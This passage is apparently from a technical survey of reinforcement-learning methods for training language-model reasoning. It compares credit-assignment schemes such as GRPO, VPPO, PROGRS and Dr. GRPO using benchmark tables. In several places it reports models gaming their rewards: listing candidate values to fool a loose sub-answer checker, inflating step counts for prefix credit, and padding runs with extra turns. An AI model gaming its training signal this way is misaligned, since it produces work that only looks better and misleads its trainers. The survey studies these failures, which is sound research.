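*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) found a stronger asymmetry. Its method gives more weight to tokens that affect the final answer. It measures how much small changes to each earlier token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the network) affect the probability of the model's own answer. It converts these measurements into weights between 0.5 and 5, where 1 is neutral, and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight.

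Pala and colleagues applied the weights to right solutions, wrong solutions or both. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six math benchmarks.

| Solutions with weighted tokens | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (GRPO) | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| Right only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| Wrong only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
| All | 58.15 | 58.79 |

Pala and colleagues explain the result by how the weights are distributed. In the middle of correct solutions, the average weight was close to 1, which suggests that many steps contributed about equally. The average was higher in the middle of incorrect solutions. They hypothesize that a mistake concentrates the sensitivity on the tokens around it, so the weights are more useful for finding errors than for finding the steps that made a solution succeed.

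They also conclude that positive reinforcement alone is insufficient, but the experiment doesn't test this, because every run learned from both right and wrong solutions and only the token weights differed. Their explanation is also incomplete, because sensitivity shows which tokens the answer depends on, and those tokens may be correct. In Solution B of the pens example, the wrong answer 32 depends on the correct product 36, so GRAIL may penalize 36 more heavily.

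Another possible explanation is that weights above 1 make the penalties stronger overall. Tang and colleagues got their best results with relatively larger penalties and without trying to locate errors, so a fair control would increase all the penalties in wrong solutions equally. On Qwen3-4B, weighting only the wrong solutions was just 0.7 points better than weighting all of them. GRAIL as a whole improved on GRPO by 2.6 points on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but Pala and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions only on the two Qwen3 models.

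### When penalties hit sound steps

The softmax formulas treat each next-token choice as separate, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. A penalty on one solution can therefore also make similar solutions less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each problem, they took a fresh copy of the model, made a single GRPO update on 8 solutions, and checked how the probability of the correct solutions had changed.

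Under GRPO, many right solutions became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties for wrong solutions, the log-probabilities of many right solutions rose several times as much. The smallest increases under GRPO came on problems where the wrong solutions were almost right. In one problem, which asked for the number of odd primes below 30, the model listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized the whole solution, including the steps it shared with right solutions. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use tools, and finds that the harm grows when wrong solutions resemble right ones or when the model gives them a low probability.

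Deng and colleagues removed or reduced the penalty on some tokens in wrong solutions, choosing the tokens whose internal representations were most similar to those in right solutions. On five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.9% with this method, 41.1% with GRPO and 39.8% with no penalties. Most of the 0.8-point gain over GRPO comes from a single AIME problem, but four other runs gained between 0.9 and 2.4 points. Training without penalties raised the probability of right solutions most but gave the lowest accuracy of the three, so a penalty can be useful even when it makes some right solutions less likely.

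*ResRL* (2026) also reduces penalties on content that right and wrong solutions share. It reports 9.4% higher average accuracy on mathematical reasoning than training on wrong solutions alone gives.

Strong penalties can also make training unstable. Trainers usually generate solutions with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that learning from wrong solutions widened this gap, and that larger negative advantages widened it further. Training can collapse if the gap becomes too large, so A3PO removes its extra weights over time.

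### The case for rewarding right solutions

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) showed how much a model can learn from correct solutions alone. Its method, RAFT++, samples four solutions per problem, discards the incorrect ones and trains on the rest with PPO's clipping. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three math benchmarks, with each score averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

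| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Right solutions only (RAFT++) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain policy gradient, +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| +1 and −1, mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Both models came within a point of GRPO when trained without penalties. Adding penalties in the simplest way, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, made the results worse, especially for the Llama model. The Llama result is the best evidence here about penalties from outside the Qwen family.

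These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' pass@1 scores, where training on right solutions alone was 2 points behind GRPO on MATH and 1 point ahead on AIME 2025. The two papers differ mainly over what to measure. Training on right solutions alone loses most when a user can sample many solutions and pick out a correct one, and little when the user wants a single answer.

The loss of variety does matter over a longer run. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues partly fixed this without penalties by raising the clipping limit. The limit is usually a 20% rise in probability, so a token in a correct answer that starts at 1% gets no further push above 1.2%. A 28% limit on the Llama model kept entropy more stable and improved the later stages of training.

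Xiong and colleagues traced the poor results of the plain policy gradient to problems where every sampled solution was wrong. Removing these problems improved the training reward more than any other single change, which fits the earlier argument that penalties add only noise on problems the model never solves. But the harm from these problems is not the whole explanation. Subtracting the mean reward of each problem's solutions also gives every solution an advantage of zero when all are wrong, yet it did not improve the training reward in the same experiments.

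Rewards also have an advantage when right solutions are rare. Suppose two wrong tokens have probabilities of 60% and 39%, and the right one 1%. With the same step size as before, penalizing the 60% token moves almost all the freed probability to the other wrong token and raises the right one only to 1.02%. Rewarding the right token once raises it to 4.3%. The average effect over many samples is still the same, because the right token rarely comes up. But when it does, a trainer who discards right solutions loses the most informative sample in the batch.

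### Whether penalties teach better reasoning

These experiments all measure training by final answers or by variety, and neither shows whether the reasoning is sound. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if one of 256 attempts ends in the right number, even by a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses more widely can score higher without reasoning any better. Tang and colleagues also counted short sequences of tokens that had not appeared earlier in training, and found more of them when the model was trained with penalties alone. They interpret this as the discovery of new reasoning paths, but garbled text would also contain many new sequences.

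Using only positive or only negative final-answer rewards doesn't identify the faulty steps either. In the pens example, training on wrong solutions alone still penalizes B's correct product, and training on right solutions alone still rewards C's two errors. To penalize only the faulty part of a solution, the trainer has to know where the first error is, as in some of the methods in the next section.

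## Making step rewards depend on the final answer

In the pens example, the step scores conflict with the final answer for two solutions. C reaches the correct answer, 31, but the scorer rejects both of its steps. B reaches the wrong answer, 32, but its first step is sound. If the trainer adds the two kinds of reward, their relative sizes determine which has more influence. Alternatively, the final answer can determine when, where or how strongly the step rewards count.

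### Four ways to combine the two signals

- Addition: the trainer pays every step reward, whatever the final answer.
- Gate: the trainer pays step rewards only when the final answer is right.
- Filter: the trainer drops the rollouts on which the two signals disagree, and trains on the rest with the final-answer reward alone.
- Schedule: the trainer multiplies the step rewards by a weight that changes during training, here from 1 to 0.

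Suppose the filter drops a correct solution if its average step reward is negative and an incorrect one if its average is positive. The step rewards are again +0.2 and −0.2, and a correct answer earns 1.

| Method | A, sound | B, slips at the end | C, right by luck | D, A with restatements | B with restatements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Gate | 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
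| Filter | 1 | 0 | dropped | 1 | dropped |
| Schedule, weight 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Schedule, weight 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gate gives A to D the same totals as addition, because B's two step rewards cancel anyway. But it changes the credit within B. Under addition, B's return is 0 from the first line and −0.2 from the second. Under the gate, both returns are 0, so the update no longer treats the sound first line differently from the slip in the second.

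In exchange, the gate makes damaging padding much less attractive. Under addition, an extra step that earns *a* and lowers the chance of a right answer by δ pays if *a* > R × δ, where R is the reward for a right answer. Under the gate, if that chance was V, the expected return goes from R × V to (R + *a*) × (V − δ), so the step pays only if

a × V > (R + a) × δ

With R = 1, *a* = 0.2 and V = 0.1, adding the rewards makes the step worthwhile even if the step destroys every chance of a right answer. Under the gate, the step is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 1.7 percentage points. A harmless restatement still earns extra reward under both, so D keeps its lead.

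The filter removes that lead. Once C is gone, A, B and D have rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and subtracting the mean leaves advantages of +0.33, −0.67 and +0.33. The wrong product 3×12=34 is neither reinforced nor discouraged. But B's correct first line gets the same penalty as its last, and the computation used to generate C is wasted. A stricter filter that also dropped B would leave two correct solutions with advantages of zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. PROF, a method from 2025, is a filter of this kind. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes it as filtering solutions by whether their step scores are consistent with their results.

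The schedule preserves all the information early in training but loses it later. Once the weight reaches zero, C and A receive the same reward again, so the reward no longer prevents the model from drifting back to lucky solutions.

### Paying for steps only after a right answer

In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models with step rewards that depend on the final answer. The models alternate between private thinking and short public answers, so each solution contains sub-answers that a program can check. The training problems came from Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) and Musique (questions that require combining facts from several documents). Both datasets include reference sub-answers, so the method needs no process reward model (PRM).

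The total reward has three parts:

- format: +1 if valid, −1 if not
- final answer, graded only if the format is valid: +2 if right, −1.5 if wrong, −2 if unreadable
- sub-answers: a bonus of up to 0.5, subject to conditions

The model receives the bonus only if

(format valid) and (final answer right) and Acc(B) > Acc(B − 1) − ε

where Acc(B) is the model's accuracy on the current training batch, Acc(B − 1) is its accuracy on the previous one, and ε is 0.05. The last condition is supposed to withhold the bonus when the model is getting worse at the main task. With only 16 questions in a batch, though, accuracy can easily change by more than 5 points by chance, so this condition must switch the bonus on and off partly at random.

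Xie and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the bonus. Suppose a puzzle needs three sub-answers, and the model's first and third are correct. Partial credit gives 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33. The all-or-none rule gives 0. The time-discounted rule weights each correct sub-answer by one over its position in the output, giving 0.5 × (1 + 1/3)/3, or 0.22. All three rules give 0.5 when every sub-answer is right. This is the maximum bonus, so a model can't raise its reward indefinitely by writing more sub-answers.

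The table gives accuracy (%) for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after training with PPO. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU covers academic subjects. The model did not train on GPQA, MMLU or MATH.

| Reward for sub-answers | Knights and Knaves | Musique | GPQA | MMLU | MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.7 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 42.9 | 28.8 | 41.6 |
| Always paid | 31.3 | 64.0 | 30.3 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 39.2 |
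| Conditional, partial credit | 49.8 | 69.0 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 29.8 | 47.8 |
| Conditional, all or none | 51.3 | 69.5 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 30.8 | 48.9 |
| Conditional, time-discounted | 53.3 | 71.0 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 31.3 | 50.1 |

Always rewarding correct sub-answers lowered the average by 2.4 points, while the conditional versions raised it by 6 to 9. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unconditional bonus led the model to favor correct sub-answers over a correct final answer. The drop is less certain than the gains. The test sets have 198 to 300 questions each, so sampling error alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.4 points.

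The conditional gain is too large for that explanation, but it is uneven. With the time-discounted rule, scores on Knights and Knaves and GPQA rose by about 18 points each, while scores on the other three rose by 1 to 3. An 18-point gain on graduate science questions is surprising for a small model trained on logic puzzles and document questions. Xie and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the highest test score for every method, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate. The conditional bonus produced smaller gains elsewhere, adding 3.9 points to a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points to the small model when GRPO replaced PPO.

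The ablation turns on all three conditions together, so it doesn't show which one matters. The training curves suggest another possible explanation. The model received the bonus mostly early in training, so the conditions also acted as a schedule.

The position of the sub-answers also mattered. The bonus raised average accuracy on four of the benchmarks by 10.3 points when the model wrote sub-answers during its reasoning, but by only 1.4 points when it finished all its reasoning first. A correct sub-answer may help mainly because the model can build on it.

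Making step rewards depend on the final answer does not prevent models from exploiting a loose checker. In an early version, Xie and colleagues accepted any sub-answer that contained the reference answer, and the models learned to list candidate values one after another. Requiring an exact match stopped this.

The main drawback of a gate is that it gives no reward on problems the model can't yet solve, where step rewards could help most. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* with a deliberately simple task, in which a model has to produce one particular film quotation. When only the full quotation was rewarded, Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. At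 those starting rates, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight rollouts is 25% for Qwen2-7B and 4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Clay and colleagues also found that a model can learn behavior it almost never shows at first if the reward gives accurate partial credit, for example for text that is closer to the quotation, but a gate would withhold that credit.

### Crediting the sound start of a failed solution

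Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, do nearly the opposite. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), consults a PRM only when the final answer is wrong, and only to find the first error. It gives the text before that error some credit. The return for each token is

- 1, if the final answer is right
- α, if the final answer is wrong and the token comes before the first error
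- 0, if the final answer is wrong and the token belongs to the first wrong step or comes later

VPPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the mean, each failed solution counts as α times the share of its tokens that earn credit. The main experiments use α = 0.5.

In the pens example, suppose B's two lines are equally long. B then counts as 0.25 toward the group's mean, which is 0.81. A, C and D get an advantage of +0.19 on every line, while B gets −0.31 on its correct line and −0.81 on its wrong one. The advantages on the correct product 3×12=36, which appears in A, B and D, add up to +0.06. With a final-answer reward minus the mean, they would add up to −0.25, so VPPO encourages the correct product overall instead of discouraging it. But the wrong product in C still gets +0.19, because VPPO never checks solutions that end in the right answer.

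B's sound line still has a negative advantage because most of the group succeeded. In the failed rollouts that Liu and colleagues examined, the sound prefix averaged 34% of the steps. A prefix of that length gets a negative advantage once the model solves a problem more than about 40% of the time. They found it better to raise these negative advantages to zero for Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to follow instructions, but left them negative for two base models.

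One argument for saving these beginnings is that 88% of 3,000 failed rollouts had at least one correct step before the first error. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, then sampled 32 continuations from the correct beginning of each failed solution. On 8 problems, all 32 original solutions failed but at least one continuation succeeded. This comparison exaggerates the value of the beginnings because a problem with 32 failures can get up to about 1,000 continuations, and 1,000 attempts from scratch would probably have solved some of these problems too.

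They also prove a result for an idealized tree of reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare. For a tree with H layers, the number of samples needed grows at least like 2ᴴ/H with a final-answer reward, and at most like H, ignoring logarithmic factors, with the prefix reward. Intuitively, a learner with prefix credit can get the first step right, then the second, and so on, while a learner with only a final-answer reward must find the whole path by chance before it learns anything.

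Rewarding the whole prefix led the model to write more and more steps, which Liu and colleagues call *step inflation*. They explain that the model splits a large step containing an error into small ones, so that more of the text falls before the error. A calculation suggests that the model also has an incentive to write filler before a risky step. Suppose the risky step has a chance q of leading to the right answer. Its expected return is q, because an error earns 0. If the model writes a harmless sentence first, that sentence earns 1 if the solution succeeds and α if it fails, or q + (1 − q)α on average. With q = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the filler has an expected return of 0.8 and the risky step 0.6. The whole failed solution earns α either way, so the filler doesn't raise the total. It only looks better when the model is choosing its next step, like the extra step under Gao and colleagues' Delta.

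To counter this, Liu and colleagues give no reward for the end of the prefix. They leave out as many tokens as the problem statement contains, the cutoff that worked best in their tests. The number of steps fell substantially and accuracy improved. This rule also takes credit away from short solutions. In the pens example, the question is longer than B's first line, so B would get no reward.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on MATH problems. They scored each solution step with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and treated the first step that scored below 0.8 as the first error. They chose this threshold using ProcessBench. Scoring made each training step take about 10% longer. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

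| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Final answer plus average PRM score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Failed solutions scored by their share of correct steps | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

The most informative comparison is between VPPO and the method in the row above it, which also looks for the first error in a failed solution but turns the error's position into a single score for the whole solution. That method did worse than plain GRPO on both base models, which suggests that where credit is assigned matters more than how much is assigned. But the two methods also differ in another way, because VPPO drops the standard deviation and the other method keeps it. VPPO's lead over GRPO is between 1.4 and 1.9 points. On the 8-billion-parameter model,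 more than two thirds of that lead comes from one contest, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

The next table gives pass@k (%) averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Model and training | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 15.4 | 28.8 | 33.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, VPPO | 17.4 | 32.3 | 36.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO | 19.1 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
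| Qwen3-8B-Base, VPPO | 20.5 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 28.1 | 48.2 | 54.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, VPPO | 29.5 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 70.6 |

VPPO improved pass@128 by 2.5 to 6.6 points on all three models, although it fell slightly behind GRPO on Qwen3-4B at k = 8 and 16. Training only on wrong solutions can also preserve variety, but it penalizes sound beginnings along with the errors. VPPO penalizes mainly what follows the first error, so the model can keep a promising start and try different continuations. The method's weakness is that it identifies steps by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the model decides where to put them.

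### Ranking wrong solutions against each other

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues use step scores on every solution, but prevent them from rewarding wrong answers as a group. Their method, PROGRS, starts with the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer and adds a weighted process score S:

- right answer: final-answer advantage + λ × S
- wrong answer: final-answer advantage + λ × (S − average S of the wrong solutions in the group)

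In one of their examples, the model had to maximize an expression in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The write-up was orderly, and its process score was 0.736. Wrong solutions to the same problem averaged 0.643, so subtracting that average left a bonus of only 0.093. In the pens example, B is the only wrong solution, so its adjusted score is zero whatever score the PRM gives it.

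The process score also penalizes uneven reasoning. A frozen PRM estimates the chance of success after each step. PROGRS groups the steps in threes and lowers a group's score when its three estimates differ a lot. Estimates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, but the penalty reduces this to about 0.47. Three estimates of 0.7 keep the full 0.7. Since PROGRS averages the group scores instead of adding them up, padding a solution with extra steps brings little benefit.

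The subtraction changes the average update because it applies only to wrong solutions. Adding a constant to the rewards of wrong solutions alone raises the total probability of being wrong, and the purpose of the subtraction is to remove that effect. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces noise, like a baseline, but that would be true only if it applied to every solution.

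PROGRS is less safe when every solution in a group has the same result. If all are wrong, the final-answer advantages are zero, and the model becomes more likely to write the wrong solutions with above-average scores. The solution that answered 3/4 would be one of them. If all are right, every solution keeps its full positive score, so the update reinforces whichever solutions the model happened to sample.

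Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH problems. They compared PROGRS, using 8 rollouts per problem, with DAPO, using final-answer rewards and 16 rollouts. Averaged over ten runs, PROGRS reached 74.9% on the 500-problem MATH test, against 69.7% for DAPO, and 59.0% on AMC 2023, against 52.0%. The AMC set has only 40 problems, so the difference there is about three problems. The gain over DAPO combines the effects of the PRM, the penalty for uneven scores and the subtraction. Removing the subtraction left accuracy on AIME 2024 unchanged but lengthened solutions from 1,082 to 1,148 tokens per problem.

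### Building the final answer into the scorer

The final answer can also shape the step scores before the model's training begins. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scorer whose step rewards add up to a prediction of the final result. They call it Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). For each step t, the scorer estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at this step, given that it hadn't done so before. The chance that it is still on a path to the right answer after step t is then

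S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the rewards for a finished solution add up to the log of its estimated chance of being right.

Suppose the scorer gives the line 3×12=36 an h of 0.05, A's last line 0.02 and B's last line 0.9. A's rewards are then −0.05 and −0.02, and B's are −0.05 and −2.30. The sound first line gets the same small deduction in both solutions, and B's slip accounts for nearly all of B's total deduction. A restatement can't earn anything, because no reward is above zero. But C's two errors count as harmless, because the scorer learns during training to give a low h to every step of a solution with a right answer.

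Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential shaping, with log S(t) as the potential, and cite the theorem that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward. They recommend CRM for the setting where no program checks the final answer. The original reward there is zero everywhere, so the guarantee means little. The model maximizes the scorer's estimate of success, spread over the steps.

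Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with four other scorers trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data from the same starting model. In beam search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples, CRM reached 64.1% on the 500 MATH problems, against 61.1% for the best rival and 60.1% for an ordinary PRM. Its lead was smaller when the scorers chose among 32 finished solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (56.6% against 55.2%), and on an easier test set another scorer usually did better. They also used the scorers in reinforcement learning, and report that CRM resisted reward hacking better than the others and performed about as well as checking the answer.

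### Lowering the weight of step rewards over time

The video-editing study, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tests a schedule in the most detail. The researchers built four kinds of editing task from films and their released trailers. The agent selects the shots for a stretch of trailer (Content Selection), puts them in order (Narrative Sequencing), chooses where each one starts and ends (Rough Cut), or adds dialogue, music and transitions to a fixed sequence (Fine Cut). They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films, running each test task four times.

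A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn as +1, 0 or −1, and the trainer averaged three such scores. The advantage of a turn was

final-result advantage + λ × normalised turn score

The normalisation compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other rollouts. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5. In another, it was 0.5 until update 20, then fell along a cubic curve to 0.06 at update 25 and zero by update 30.

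| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Final result only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Plus turn scores, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Plus turn scores, falling weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the agent did worse on three kinds of task than with the final result alone, and it did worse on Content Selection than before training. It used up its budget before finishing in 44.1% of test runs, compared with 0.3% with the final result alone and 6.2% with the falling weight. The average run grew from 45 turns to 82 with the fixed weight and to 57 with the falling weight.

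The longer runs more likely come from the scoring rubric, which gives +1 to a turn that uncovers new, relevant information, 0 to a routine file operation, and no credit for producing a valid answer file by itself. Extra turns don't simply add reward, as D's restatements do, because the normalised scores at each turn average zero across the group. But if four rollouts inspect more footage at turn 30 and four write out their answer, then with λ = 0.5 the turn scores add about 0.47 to the advantage of inspecting and subtract the same from finishing. The final result can still favor finishing, but it has to outweigh this effect at every turn.

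The agent trained with the falling weight kept much of the useful behavior. It looked at an average of 130 images per run, compared with 84 when trained on the final result alone and 144 when trained with the fixed weight. It also wrote longer reasoning than in either of those cases. This fits the researchers' explanation that the agent learns to inspect its material from the turn scores and later learns to stop from the final result.

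They also tried a still denser signal, training the model to match the token-by-token predictions of a frozen copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy saw reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When it saw suggestions for the next turn, the score fell to 0.044. These runs used one rollout per task instead of eight, so the comparison isn't even, but more feedback per token didn't guarantee better learning.

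### Whether long tasks need step rewards

Almost nine tenths of the overall gain from the falling weight came from Fine Cut tasks. These took about 65 turns after training on the final result alone, while the other three kinds took 32 to 38. Step rewards may help on long tasks and matter little on short ones, but these results don't establish this.

A plausible reason, according to the study, is that good and bad turns were more mixed in the untrained model's Fine Cut runs. The researchers measured this as 2 × min(good, bad)/(good + bad), which is 0 if all scored turns are of one kind and 1 if they are evenly split. Fine Cut scored 0.65 and the others between 0.30 and 0.39. The more mixed a run is, the more often a single reward for the whole run credits bad turns or penalizes good ones.

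But Fine Cut differs from the other tasks in more than length. It had the lowest starting score, which left the most room to improve, and it is the only task that requires a finished video with sound. Its score also comes entirely from a language-model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing are scored with exact formulas. The turn scores came from a different model in the same family, so they may have taught the agent to produce what models in that family rate highly. This can't be the whole explanation, since Narrative Sequencing improved by 0.052 with no judge in its final score, and Rough Cut, where judges supply 60% of the score, didn't improve.

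The evidence is also thin. The Fine Cut result comes from 26 test tasks and one training run per method. The researchers chose when to lower the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and they started the falling-weight run from that run's checkpoint at update 20. Because the two runs share their first 20 updates, the comparison between the schedules is fairly clean, but the best result depends on a single early run that may have been lucky. Runs with other random seeds would show how often the schedule works, and the right time to lower the weight could differ on a new task.

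Other research is mixed. *ToolRL* found that gradually shifting weight towards correctness beat fixed scales on two of three models, in tasks much shorter than these. The video-editing study itself cites Pu and colleagues (2026), who argue that final-result rewards can suffice even on long tasks if the agent explores widely enough. A direct test would vary the length of one kind of task while keeping the grading the same, for example by asking for trailers with 5, 10 or 20 shots.

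## Length, soundness and openness of the trained reasoning

In the video-editing study, rewarding an agent for good habits almost doubled the average length of its runs. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no reward for length, yet its solutions kept getting longer throughout training. Part of this growth may come from how the training update is calculated, though many researchers took it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

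### How averaging over tokens lengthens wrong solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's objective averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over the rollouts. Each token in a rollout with advantage A and T tokens therefore gets a weight of A/T. As a result, correct solutions get a stronger push per token when they are short, and wrong solutions get a milder penalty per token when they are long.

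In the pens example, B has an advantage of −1.73. Suppose the model has already made B's mistake and then gives a wrong answer, stopping at 20 tokens half the time and rambling on to 100 the other half. Without division by length, the penalties for stopping and rambling would cancel on average. With it, the penalty per token is 0.087 for stopping and 0.017 for rambling, so the model learns to ramble. The effect reverses after a sound solution. An advantage of +0.58 becomes +0.029 per token at 20 tokens and +0.006 at 100, so the model learns to stop.

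Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the solution's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. They found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, although PPO's published objective doesn't divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text has the same fixed length.

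One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, solutions grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, GRPO's solutions kept growing but Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong solutions on the test problems were also substantially shorter than GRPO's. GRPO's length bias therefore explains some but not all of the growth. Dr. GRPO removes two of GRPO's divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

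Researchers still disagree about how much this bias matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, presents Dr. GRPO as a standard fix. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO, because right and wrong solutions contribute about equally to each update. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole solutions instead of single tokens.

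The balance comes from subtracting the group mean, which makes the advantages sum to zero. If 2 of 8 rollouts are right, the two right ones have a total advantage of +3.46 and the six wrong ones a total of −3.46. This weakens an argument in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that hard training problems lengthen solutions because more of the rollouts are wrong. Under GRPO, each wrong rollout has a smaller negative advantage when there are more of them, so their total still equals that of the right ones in size. The two pulls can still differ in strength, because right and wrong solutions usually have different lengths.

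### Negative rewards under PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO lengthens solutions when rewards are negative and shortens them when rewards are positive. PPO passes the final reward back along the solution, multiplying it by λ at each token. Let R be the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. If the predictions hardly change along the way, the token k places before the end has an advantage of about λᵏ × R. These advantages sum to about R/(1 − λ), however long the solution is. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, gives

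average loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

The table uses the common setting λ = 0.95. Training tries to lower the loss.

| R | Loss at 100 tokens | Loss at 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 (wrong) | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| +1 (right) | −0.20 | −0.02 |

A wrong solution has a lower loss when it is long, and a right one has a lower loss when it is short.

To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every solution earned a reward of −0.5. The solutions grew longer, and the loss fell as they grew. This correlation is weak evidence, since the formula makes the loss fall whenever wrong solutions get longer, whatever the cause. The growth is better evidence because the reward was the same at every length, so something else in the update must have made the solutions longer.

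Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu and colleagues' explanation of the bias in GRPO, arguing that a longer solution adds terms to the loss's sum as well as increasing its divisor. This is true of the loss, which for GRPO is the average of T equal terms, where T is the number of tokens in the solution, and so doesn't depend on T. But the update acts on individual tokens, and each token's weight still falls as T grows. The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests, since in PPO too the dependence on length comes from dividing by T and disappears without that division.

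According to a theorem about GRPO, a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends the solution. But it also lowers the probability of every other sampled token, which makes stopping slightly more likely at those earlier positions. The theorem doesn't establish which effect is larger.

They advise finishing training on problems that the model sometimes solves. They tried three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Solutions got shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO. They then used PPO to train on just eight MATH problems. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

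| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (500 problems) | 84.2 | 81.0 | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 | 53.1 | 2,597 | 821 |

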